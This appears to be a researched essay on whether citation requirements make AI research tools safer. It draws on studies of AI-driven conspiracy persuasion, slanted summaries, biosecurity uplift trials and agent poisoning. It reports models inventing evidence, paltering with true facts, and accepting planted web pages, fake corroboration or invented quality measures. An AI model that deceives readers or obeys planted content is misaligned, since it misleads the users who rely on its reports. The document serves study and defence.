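Li and Aral tested coloured highlighting that showed which statements Google had found support for and which it had not. The highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and people spent about five seconds less on each answer. Those answers had no links, so the experiment can't show whether a warning beside a citation would lead people to open the source. It might instead make them trust the whole report less.

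### Checking for other readers

Most readers don't need to check anything if somebody else does it and publishes the result. A 20-hour expert check is impractical for one reader, but for a report with 10,000 readers it comes to about seven seconds each. Casual checks can also be enough. If one of a report's 40 citations is a planted falsehood and 60 readers each open two citations at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them opens the false one. If only one reader in a hundred checks, the report needs about 6,000 readers to get those 60. The other readers benefit only if someone who opens the false citation recognises the error and reports it where they will see it.

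This is a good reply for anything that many people read, such as a public health report or an encyclopedia article. It works less well for research tools, which usually write a new report for each user. No expert will see most of those reports, and a correction to one doesn't reach a user whose report contains the same error in different words.

Experts can publish findings that apply to many reports, such as a tool's error rate or a warning that a particular source is unreliable. They can also publish verdicts on individual claims. The DeepFact test set includes the reasoning behind each verdict so that others can challenge it. A tool could look up such findings before it cites a page, which would protect users who never open a link.

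Readers respond to other people's verdicts. Li and Aral showed some participants a line stating what percentage of users had found AI answers on the topic helpful. Low percentages reduced trust by 0.21 points compared with high ones, more than twice the effect of adding references. But the researchers had made up the percentages at random, so false verdicts can influence readers too. A published check therefore needs to include evidence that others can inspect, and someone needs to inspect it.

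## Users who want to mislead others

Published checks and spot checks work best against mistakes, because a person who uses a research tool to mislead an audience can avoid the kinds of statement that a checker would catch. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a rule about an AI's output can hinder such a person more than an honest user.

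### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Those who rated it between 25 and 75 then discussed it with an AI model in a short typed conversation. The researchers had randomly assigned the model to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false. Participants rated the theory again afterwards. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

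The first three studies had 2,724 participants and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The first used a version that had lost almost all its safeguards through extra training, and the second used the standard model. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, the instructions required the standard model to "always use accurate and truthful arguments".

| Study | Change in belief when the model argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
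|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards removed, could invent evidence | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| 2. Standard model, could invent evidence | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| 3. Standard model, accurate arguments only | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two studies, GPT-4o moved people about as far towards the theory as away from it, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's safeguards did little to stop the standard model, which tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to. Participants rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory. The truth did have one advantage in the first study, where 16% of people shifted by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

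The accuracy instruction cut the effect of arguing for the theory by 62%, from 11.9 points to 4.6. The effect of arguing against it fell only from 12.9 to 11.0, a drop that could be due to chance. Supporters of a citation requirement hope for this pattern, in which a rule greatly weakens dishonest persuasion with little effect on honest persuasion.

The comparison has weaknesses. Costello and colleagues preregistered the first two studies but not the third, although the third copied the second's design apart from the instructions. They also recruited the third study's participants separately, and these were about 11 years younger on average. But arguing against the theory worked about as well on both groups, and age did not predict how easily the AI could persuade someone, so the instruction is still the most likely explanation.

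It worked partly by stopping GPT-4o from trying to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it should have. In these conversations, the model often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out accurate facts, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. Costello and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to these conversations, but their figures suggest that the share was a little under half. For the overall average to be 4.6, belief must have risen by an average of nearly eight points in the conversations where the model did promote the theory.

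### Misleading people with true statements

GPT-4o could still mislead people after it stopped making most of its false claims. Costello and colleagues think it did this by paltering, which means choosing and arranging true statements to leave a false impression.

False claims do not seem to have been essential to persuasion, even when the model could make them freely. In the second study, the most accurate quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average for all pro-conspiracy conversations. The researchers did not assign accuracy at random, so these conversations may have been about theories with more true facts in their favour. Even then, a rule that checks facts would offer limited protection against them.

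An invented investment called Fund F01 shows how a misleading selection of true facts can pass a citation check. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) used the fund to test how AI models present evidence. GPT-5.5 drafted three favourable and three unfavourable facts about it, and the researchers reviewed them. The reader is a 60-year-old comparing ways to invest for retirement. Suppose a salesperson asks a research tool for a short, fully cited summary that encourages this client to buy, and the tool writes three sentences.

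| Sentence | Cited document | Does the document support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The fund returned 8.2% a year over the last three years. | Performance report | Yes |
| It paid a distribution in 11 of the last 12 quarters. | Payment record | Yes |
| It holds 140 securities across nine sectors. | List of holdings | Yes |

Citation precision and recall are both 100%. The client will probably conclude that the fund is a steady, diversified investment for someone close to retirement. But the tool left out the fund's largest one-year fall in the last decade (18%), its yearly expenses (1.45%), and the two-year minimum holding period for the cheaper share class. On a $200,000 holding, that fall would be $36,000 and the expenses about $2,900 a year.

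A more accurate checker would give the same result, because no sentence states that the fund is safe; the client infers it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats this as a limit on those methods. A statement can follow from its evidence, given what it means, and still mislead because of what a reader infers from it. A program that splits a text into separate claims can preserve the truth of each claim but lose what they imply together.

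A summary can mislead without leaving facts out. Giannouris and colleagues gave 12 models 160 sets of six facts like those about the fund. Each model wrote a neutral summary and another as an employee whose institution had a goal, such as enrolling more families in a health plan. The employee summaries still included 98.5% of the unfavourable facts, compared with 99.6% in the neutral ones. But 11 of the 12 models put favourable facts significantly earlier in the employee summaries, and all 12 described the facts in more favourable language.

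One summary gave a family's maximum yearly cost as "just $8,900" and described the plan's lack of out-of-network coverage, except in listed emergencies, as an "emergency safety net". The model also added that this restriction kept premiums low, which none of the six facts supported. A citation check should catch that addition, but removing it would leave the rest of the slant in place.

The slant was often mild. Two people compared the neutral and goal-driven summaries without knowing which was which. For the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, they judged the goal-driven version more misleading 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the 25 pairs with the lowest scores. However, nobody had told the models to mislead, and a user who did could probably get a stronger slant.

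### Why facts persuade

Selective truth is more of a worry because lists of facts are convincing. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found this in the experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part, most of them by discussing a political issue with one of 19 models. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values.

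Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model was simply asked to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a similar pattern. With a limit on how much it could write, the AI was no more persuasive than the human experts, and the number of checkable claims also predicted how persuasive the humans were.

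Models that offered more facts also got a larger share of them wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked a March 2025 version of GPT-4o for facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 when asked to use other strategies. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people, so a rule against them would probably leave the tool persuasive. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, the number of false ones did not predict persuasion. They also told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weights model, to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

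If a citation requirement removed every inaccurate claim from a conversation with 25 claims, 62% of them accurate, 15 or 16 accurate claims would remain, roughly twice as many as GPT-4o made under the other strategies. At 0.30 points per claim, removing the other nine or ten would reduce persuasion by about three points, and the model could replace them with more true claims. This estimate is rough because the 0.30 figure comes from comparing strategies, not from deleting claims.

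A citation requirement might even help someone who wants to mislead. It pushes a tool towards making specific factual claims, which was the most persuasive style in these experiments, and links can slightly raise the trust of readers who never open them. But a written report probably persuades less than a conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Neither Hackenburg's team nor Costello's tested the same arguments with and without links.

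### An accuracy instruction is not a citation requirement

Costello's third study is the strongest evidence for the safeguard, but it tested an instruction to be accurate rather than a requirement to cite sources. The accuracy instruction required the model to judge whether a claim was true, whereas a model can meet a citation requirement by finding a page that supports the claim, and many pages support popular conspiracy theories. Unlike a citation requirement, the instruction applied to arguments as well as facts, so it may have discouraged GPT-4o from drawing false conclusions from true statements.

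Citations would work better against invented evidence. In one conversation from the second study, GPT-4o made up evidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and the participant's confidence rose from 49% to 99%. A tool that could quote only from pages it had fetched could not have made up that evidence, though it could still have quoted a page where someone else had.

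The larger difference is that the researchers wrote the instructions in the experiments, and the participants were the audience, whereas with a research tool, the person who wants to mislead others is often the one giving the instructions. If the rule is a line in a prompt that this user can edit, they can delete it. If a company enforces the rule on its own servers, the user can choose another tool or delete the inconvenient parts of the output.

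Switching to a tool without a citation requirement need not make a user much less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict what would change people's minds, then used it to choose among replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weights model. This raised Llama's effect on opinions from about six points to nine, matching or exceeding that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone running such a model on their own computer would face no citation requirement unless they added one.

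Developers can also train the constraint into the model, which makes it harder to remove. In Costello's fourth study, 1,272 people each talked to one of four newer models, again instructed that it could invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro usually promoted the theory when told to, and raised belief by 23, 21 and 16 points. GPT-5.2 complied only 21% of the time and more often argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims in those conversations were false.

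GPT-5.2 shows that a model can resist an instruction to mislead without an accuracy rule in the prompt. But its resistance to arguing for a false conclusion is what protected the participants, and a citation requirement doesn't produce that resistance. The result also covers only one model, which predates those in use in December 2026, and a user who met this resistance could have switched to any of the other three models.

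The fourth study's results on sharing are more encouraging. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the model argued against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. After the model argued for it, that share rose by at most nine points, and the rise was not statistically significant for any of the models. People may be more careful with claims they have to put their own names to. This fits the argument that reputation deters falsehood, but participants didn't actually publish the posts.

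### Could a tool be made to show the other side?

A developer could require the tool to look for the strongest evidence against its main conclusion and cite that too. In the fund example, the tool should then cite the 18% fall and the expenses. This would also help honest users who ask leading questions, since deep research tools often gave one-sided answers to such questions in the DeepTRACE tests.

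A determined user could satisfy such a rule with a weak objection, or with a strong one in soothing language. Nearly all the slanted summaries in JANUS contained the unfavourable facts. The rule could also do harm on questions where the evidence is lopsided. A report on whether people landed on the Moon would have to include the deniers' best points, and some readers would take that as a sign of real doubt. A better rule would require any fact that could change the reader's decision, but software would struggle to identify those facts.

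Giannouris and colleagues tested a related safeguard on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They kept the institution's goal in the instructions but told the models to cover every fact without softening or exaggerating any. The shift towards favourable wording shrank by nearly two thirds in both models. That is a large reduction for one added instruction, but an AI judge scored the wording, and the test did not measure what readers believed afterwards. A company could use the instruction to stop its own assistant from slanting advice by accident, but a salesperson who wants the slant would leave it out.

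Another option is to flag what a text omits, as human fact-checkers already do. The rating scale in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), which accompanies fact-checks from the American site PolitiFact, has a "half true" grade for partly accurate statements that leave out important details or take things out of context. A citation checker that tests only whether the source supports the sentence has no such grade.

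Software should find an omission easiest to detect when the missing fact is on the cited page. If the fund's performance report gives both the 8.2% return and the 18% fall, a program could compare the sentence with the rest of the report and flag the omission. If the fall appears only in another document, the program has to search for something the text never mentions. *RCMN* (2026), which tested models on misleading public messages, suggests that this is hard. The models could often work out what a message was meant to make readers think, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled them, especially when it did so by omitting information.

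*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) addresses the harder task with a misinformation detector that looks for omissions in news stories. False stories left out comparisons and the views of people with a stake in the matter more often than true ones did. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) proposes that an AI model infer the intent behind a piece of evidence, such as selective citation, and place a warning before it. Intent is an unreliable basis for a warning because a careless summary and a deliberately slanted one can be identical. Telling the reader that the summary leaves out the 18% fall would be more useful than guessing the reason.

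Corrections have worked when tested on people. In Costello's first two studies, a second GPT-4o conversation rebutted the false claims made in the pro-conspiracy conversations, and belief dropped below where it had started. But the correcting model had the full transcript and the first model's instructions, and its task was to find false claims. The client reading about Fund F01 doesn't have the salesperson's instructions, and the text contains no false claims to correct.

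*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay that proposes remedies without testing them, suggests giving readers their own tools, such as filters for manipulative content and a browser extension that conveys a text's ideas without its powerful rhetoric. The extension could turn "just $8,900" back into "$8,900", but it would not restore a missing fact. One advantage of such tools is that the person who wrote the misleading text can't switch them off. The client could give the fund summary to a separate research tool and ask about losses and fees, but would first have to suspect that something was missing. The summary's three links work and support their sentences, so the client has little reason to suspect this.

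## Users who want dangerous knowledge or faster research

A citation requirement doesn't block true, well-documented answers to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and it may even make those answers more useful to them. This person needs accurate information and isn't trying to mislead anyone, unlike a salesperson who relies on a client not looking beyond a slanted fund summary.

### Errors as an accidental barrier

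An attacker can lose weeks of work when an AI tool gets a technical detail wrong. Novices are the most exposed to such errors because they don't know the subject well enough to notice them. If the tool gives a source for each detail, they can open the page and discard any detail it doesn't support before acting on it.

Small gains in accuracy add up over a long plan. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, the tool gets each one right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. The whole plan will be right 36% of the time (0.95 to the twentieth power). If checking the sources removed four out of five errors, each step would be right 99% of the time and the whole plan 82%. Errors matter less in real work, because people can repeat a failed step, but honest researchers still want citations because errors accumulate in this way.

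One reply is that the sources were already public, so linking to them reveals nothing new. Another is that laboratory work takes practical skill, which a novice can't get from text, with or without links.

Even public sources can be hard for a novice to find, and a research tool helps largely by finding and combining them, whether or not it shows its links. Requiring citations only lets the novice check the tool's output. How much that helps depends on how often the tool's errors would otherwise stop the novice, and on whether the novice can recognise an error by reading the source.

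### What developers reported

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety report for its deep research agent, rated the agent's chemical and biological risk as "medium" because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI also judged that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help and expected them to reach that point soon. It later reported that its o3 and o4-mini models were still below its "high" threshold.

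The deep research card mentions that the tool can produce citations, and OpenAI expected its heavy use of search to reduce false statements. The card's list of safeguards against misuse includes filtered training data, refusal training and monitoring, but not citations. OpenAI evidently saw sourcing as part of the tool's usefulness.

By 2026, Anthropic was treating several Claude models as able to give significant help to people with only a basic technical background. In Anthropic's trial for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, participants wrote laboratory plans with and without AI. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's tests, plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Opus 4.6. Errors are becoming less of a barrier as models improve, regardless of citation rules, but by this measure they haven't disappeared.

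### Trials with novices

Early laboratory trials were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2025, with eight and ten participants, and neither gave clear evidence that AI helped. Two much larger trials followed in February 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested hands-on work, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested work at a computer.

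| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Five laboratory tasks | Eight sets of questions and computer tasks |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks |
| AI group | Internet plus mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Internet plus several 2025 models, including Gemini Deep Research |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
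| Result with AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks | Over 17% accuracy |
| Result without AI | 6.6% completed the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |

The seemingly reassuring laboratory result rests on only four people who finished with AI and five who finished without it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Both groups rated online video as more helpful than any AI model, which fits the view that text is a poor way to teach manual skills.

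AI helped much more on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. On three of the four task sets that had expert scores, novices using AI beat experts who had only the internet.

Neither trial isolated the effect of citations. In the laboratory trial, the groups differed only in their access to AI. In the computer trial, everyone in the AI group could use ordinary chatbots and, up to once an hour, Gemini Deep Research, which could write detailed research reports. A later trial in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) didn't isolate the effect either, because it compared novices using Reflection's Beam with novices using another company's model. That trial was also small, its result was not statistically significant, and nobody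 tested the participants' plans in a laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of sources, almost by accident, when they gave every participant the key published paper for one task set. The advantage of AI disappeared, with participants scoring 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it. The researchers suspect this was because nobody had to search for the paper. If so, finding the right source is a large part of what AI offers a novice, and "it was already public" is a weak defense for supplying it. But the researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret.

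Researchers could measure what citations add by giving two groups the same model for harmless laboratory work, hiding the links from one group, and putting known errors into some of the answers. The trial would probably have to be larger than Hong's, since links should have a smaller effect than access to AI itself.

### Would citations have caught the errors?

The best evidence that errors protect against misuse comes from a reanalysis of the laboratory trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) compared participants' conversations with their notebooks for one task. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. In total, 27 of the 60 worked from wrong choices and another four used the wrong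 method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

That is a success rate of 41% among those whose choices were sound. If all 60 had made sound choices and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, wrong advice seems to have been an obstacle, in addition to lack of skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes.

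Citations would not necessarily have removed the obstacle, because the participants had to work out which items on the trial's own list fitted together. A link could have led them to a general explanation, but probably not to the answer.

A strict citation requirement might even have blocked a correct answer, since no source stated it. The rule could hinder a dangerous user in this way, by stopping the tool from drawing its own inferences, but it would hinder a vaccine researcher just as much. The exception for clearly marked inferences, which honest users need, would let the answer through.

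Novices also have to make good use of the sources they open. In the computer trial, 83% tried to verify what the models told them. But the models often scored higher alone than with a novice, and novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so the novices' own checks may have done as much harm as good. However, Zhang and colleagues inferred from an automated analysis of participants' written answers that correcting major errors, and to a lesser extent consulting sources, explained more of the benefit of AI than its explanations did. This supports the worry about citations only weakly, because the corrections could have come from the models themselves.

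People with some training are a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with university-level knowledge of biology may gain more because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. They could probably make better use of citations too.

The need for practical skill offers some protection, but how much is disputed. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) found that recent models still do comparatively badly on laboratory questions that depend on an expert's unwritten knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire, but argue that people can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks or months and that relying on their inexperience is a poor security strategy. The laboratory trial lasted only eight weeks, so it can't rule out that determined novices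 would do better with more time.

Leaving out citations to preserve the errors would be a mistake, because honest users would lose a way to check answers and better models would remove many of the errors anyway. Some researchers propose adding errors on purpose. Scale AI, which took part in the computer trial, suggests that plausible but incorrect answers to high-risk questions may deter people more than refusals, which are easy to recognise. The trial didn't compare the two, since it varied access to AI and not how models declined. Deliberate errors would also conflict with a citation requirement, because the tool would have to attach a false source to its false answer. A legitimate scientist whom the tool mistook for an attacker could then act on the false answer.

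### Faster research

Better sourcing helps a company racing to build more powerful AI for the same reason it helps a novice, and the company's staff have the expertise to check the claims. Kosmos, which cites a paper or a notebook for nearly everything it reports, would be as useful for a risky project as for a safe one.

The same replies apply to machine learning research, where the papers are mostly public and researchers still have to run the experiments after a good literature review. Errors also hinder people less in machine learning than in a biology laboratory, because an engineer can often find a mistake by running the code. Citations therefore probably account for only a small part of any speedup.

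AI that does the research itself is likely to speed research up most. In 2025, OpenAI rated its deep research tool a medium risk for speeding up AI development because of its coding ability, but noted that it still did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in 2026, it reported that the model, with only high-level human input, had trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. Neither result is evidence about citations, or about whether they would help safety research more than risky research.

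Anthropic tries to slow its rivals more directly. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company restricts the use of its Fable model for machine-learning work plausibly relevant to training frontier models. Anthropic first announced that it would alter a narrow set of these requests without telling the user. After strong objections, it dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, and a user who triggers the restriction now sees that a weaker model is answering.

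### Safeguards that look at the request or the user

Unlike a citation requirement, a refusal can stop an answer that is true and well sourced. But refusals are far from reliable. Outside testers got around some of deep research's refusals before its release, and in September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its other recent models. *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes harmful reports obtained from deep research agents whose underlying models refuse the same request in chat. In the computer trial, 90% of the people with AI didn't mention any difficulty with safeguards, but this doesn't measure how often the models refused.

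A developer can also exclude hazardous sources. OpenAI filtered dangerous material out of its training data, but a tool that searches the web might find such material again, so the developer would have to block those pages too. A citation requirement could help, because a tool that may state only what it can cite couldn't answer from its training when a page is blocked. These two safeguards still wouldn't stop the tool from drawing dangerous conclusions from harmless pages, and biologists with good reasons to read the blocked pages couldn't do so through the tool.

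Refusals and blocked pages depend on content, but the same answer may be safe for one person and dangerous for another. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes sorting a model's answers into risk categories and checking whether the user has the credentials for that category. Everyday questions would need no verification, while advanced bioengineering would need confirmation from the user's institution. Wybitul hasn't tested the scheme and acknowledges problems with privacy, unequal access and false alarms.

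Anthropic has similarly released a model in two versions. According to its system card, Fable 5 is for general use and blocks tasks in high-risk fields such as biology, while Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted and more limited access. The safeguards also hinder honest users, as thezvi found that a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" went to a weaker model.

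Usage logs let a company see what a person does over time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report has five case studies of researchers who used Claude for biology with possible dual uses, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Anthropic caught these cases and chose to publish them, so they don't show how many it missed.

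A record of what a tool cited differs from a record of who asked, as one blocked request shows. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more harmful. According to Anthropic, the institution named on the application was one reason for concern (The National, 2026). A list of the papers behind such an application would probably look much like any other scientist's bibliography. It could help a reviewer check the science, but it wouldn't identify the applicant or the institution.

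A list of sources could still help an investigator who already has the log, for example by showing that one account had gathered material on each part of a dangerous project over several weeks. The company would have to store the list with the user's identity, which honest users may dislike. Fable 5 users must accept 30 days of data retention. None of this helps with someone who runs an open-weights model on their own computer, because no company sees the questions or the sources.

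## False material planted in the sources

A research tool can cite a source accurately and still be wrong if someone has planted a falsehood in that source.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) simulated planting false material about an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca. They asked Co-STORM, an open-source research agent, for the best Mexican food near Austin, and added one sentence praising the restaurant to the text the agent received from a Reddit thread. Co-STORM described Sol Azteca as "highly recommended" and cited the thread. If the sentence had been in the thread itself, a reader who opened the link would have found praise that supported the recommendation.

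*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, calls this citation laundering. The planted page gains credibility because it appears in a professional-looking report among many sound sources. Citation checks don't test whether a source is true, so the Sol Azteca claim would pass them. A reader who opens only a few links will probably miss it.

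### Pages that tools read again and again

Zhang and colleagues gave three open-source research agents 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where ordinary people can post, mainly Reddit, and the same pages recurred across different questions on a topic. The researchers then intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the text from one such page per topic, without changing anything on the live web.

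The agents retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs. Between 34% and 61% of all reports cited it, and 22% to 37% mentioned the invented product or business by name. The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text, and Luo and colleagues repeat this. But in the paper's results table, that range is the share of reports that mentioned the invented name, counting only runs in which the agent retrieved the page.

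All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. They usually saw only a short extract from each page, so 13 planted words made up a large part of the extract. When the researchers gave the agents whole Reddit threads and altered three threads per topic, the planted text was at most 4% of what the agents read, but 18% to 31% of reports still mentioned the invention.

Zhang and colleagues couldn't test commercial products without posting false material for real users to find, so they counted citations instead. Sites open to public posting received 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but 0.4% (three of 748) of those from OpenAI's agent. OpenAI's agent may have read more of these pages than it cited, but the gap suggests that developers have considerable control over how exposed their products are to planted material.

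After an early draft of the paper came out, moderators of medical supplement forums reported that people were already planting material for AI tools to find. Zhang and colleagues then simulated such an attack with 460 questions about supplements. In 10% of its reports, Co-STORM recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

The simplest defence is to exclude these sites. Zhang and colleagues warn that this makes reports worse, but the average quality score in their test fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score doesn't fully capture the loss of first-hand experience, which seems right for a question about how to cancel a subscription. For a question about an unapproved drug, excluding anonymous forum posts seems worth that loss.

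### Planted pages that seem to agree

A careful researcher who finds a surprising claim looks for a second source. An attacker can plant that too.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested ten AI agents on 120 shopping questions. The agents searched a collection of about 72,000 real web pages and 770 planted ones that promoted invented brands. The researchers compared three versions of the planted pages, keeping the number of pages the same. The first simply asserted a false claim, the second placed it in a plausible guide or review, and the third added apparent corroboration, such as ratings, certificates and user feedback.

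Three of the ten agents show how much the results varied. Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent recommended an invented brand, even weakly, after seeing a planted page about it.

| Model and instructions | Claim alone | Claim in a plausible setting | Claim with apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, standard | 30% | 39% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, warned about planted pages | 17% | 20% | 33% |
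| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 33% | 48% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, warned | 33% | 49% | 43% |
| Kimi K3, standard | 38% | 32% | 36% |
| Kimi K3, warned | 11% | 24% | 19% |

An AI judge also scored, from 0 to 2, how well the agents recognised that the evidence was unreliable. With standard instructions, the average fell from 1.02 for the bare claim to 0.33 for the claim with apparent corroboration. Individual models didn't always follow this pattern, and Kimi K3 was about as easy to fool at every level.

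The warning made agents check more often. They searched for independent evidence about the invented brand and opened a new, genuine page in 17% of runs, up from about 2%. This share was the same however convincing the planted pages were. But the warned agents still recommended the invented brand in 29% of runs with the bare claim and 39% with apparent corroboration.

A citation requirement does not protect against planted material and could make the problem worse, because three links after a sentence look like stronger evidence than one, even if the same person wrote all three pages.

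### False research documents

Shopping advice may be an easy target, since genuine product pages are promotional too. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) used 100 research tasks instead. For each task, they chose a false conclusion, had an AI model write documents supporting it, and added these to the documents that two open-source research agents could retrieve. They ran each agent with three models.

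No report reached the false conclusion without planted documents. With one planted document, an average of 54.7% of reports presented the false conclusion as a finding, and with five the average rose only to 58.3%. Timing mattered much more. The share was 44.2% when the false material arrived during the research and 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Further research after reading a false document evidently gives an agent some chance to discard it.

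These rates don't show how often a planted document would reach a tool through an ordinary search, because the researchers made sure the agents encountered the documents. For Gemini Deep Research, they had to supply the documents as a user's own files, with web search left on. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. Gemini may reasonably give more weight to a user's own files than to a page it finds online. It adopted the conclusion in only 8% of reports when the documents appeared to come from institutions with little authority.

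Five AI models with web access had judged all of these documents false before the experiment began, and three of those models also powered the agents. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models can recognise false material when asked to check it but still accept it during a long project. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the models that checked the documents searched a web that didn't contain them, while the agents' searches could return several documents supporting the same falsehood.

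On one of the two agents, 60% to 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. An instruction to verify evidence cut this to between 37% and 57%. Adding a separate agent to check the finished report claim by claim cut it to between 20% and 58%, but the checking agent searched the same collection and could find the planted documents again. An independent check therefore requires different search results as well as a different model.

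### Changing what counts as best

The planted pages described so far made a false claim directly. Luo and colleagues tested a less obvious method in 3,520 simulated research runs. They invented five products in each of 20 categories and created a small web of pages about them. One product in each category was clearly the best, and the attacker wanted the third-best to win. The attacker added three pages in every version of the attack.

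When the planted pages simply praised the target as the best product, it came first in 0% of reports on well-covered products and 6% of reports on products with little coverage. Adding a command addressed to AI assistants, in the style of a hidden instruction, did no better overall. But when the pages invented a measure of quality on which the target did well, it came first in 16% of reports on well-covered products and 28% of reports on those with little coverage. The share of reports that chose the right product fell from 100% to 80% and 64% respectively. Each percentage comes from 100 runs. Most of the 3,520 runs tested defences and variations.

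Every citation in such a report could be accurate, because the planted page does give the target a high score on the invented measure. The mistake is letting that score decide the ranking, and a citation checker doesn't test whether a measure should affect the ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned the invented measure in all its reports but rarely chose the winner based on it. Qwen3.8-Flash ranked the target first in nearly half its reports on products with little coverage.

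Luo and colleagues also tried a simple provenance record. When the tool searched for an idea that only one website had mentioned, the software labelled the pages it found and instructed the model not to base its conclusion on them alone. Across two models, this reduced the target's wins from 20% to 15%. Without an attack, the tool still chose the right product every time. But the software only counted websites, and one attacker can own several. When two planted sites mentioned the invented measure, the labels reduced the target's wins only from 18.8% to 17.5%, which could be chance.

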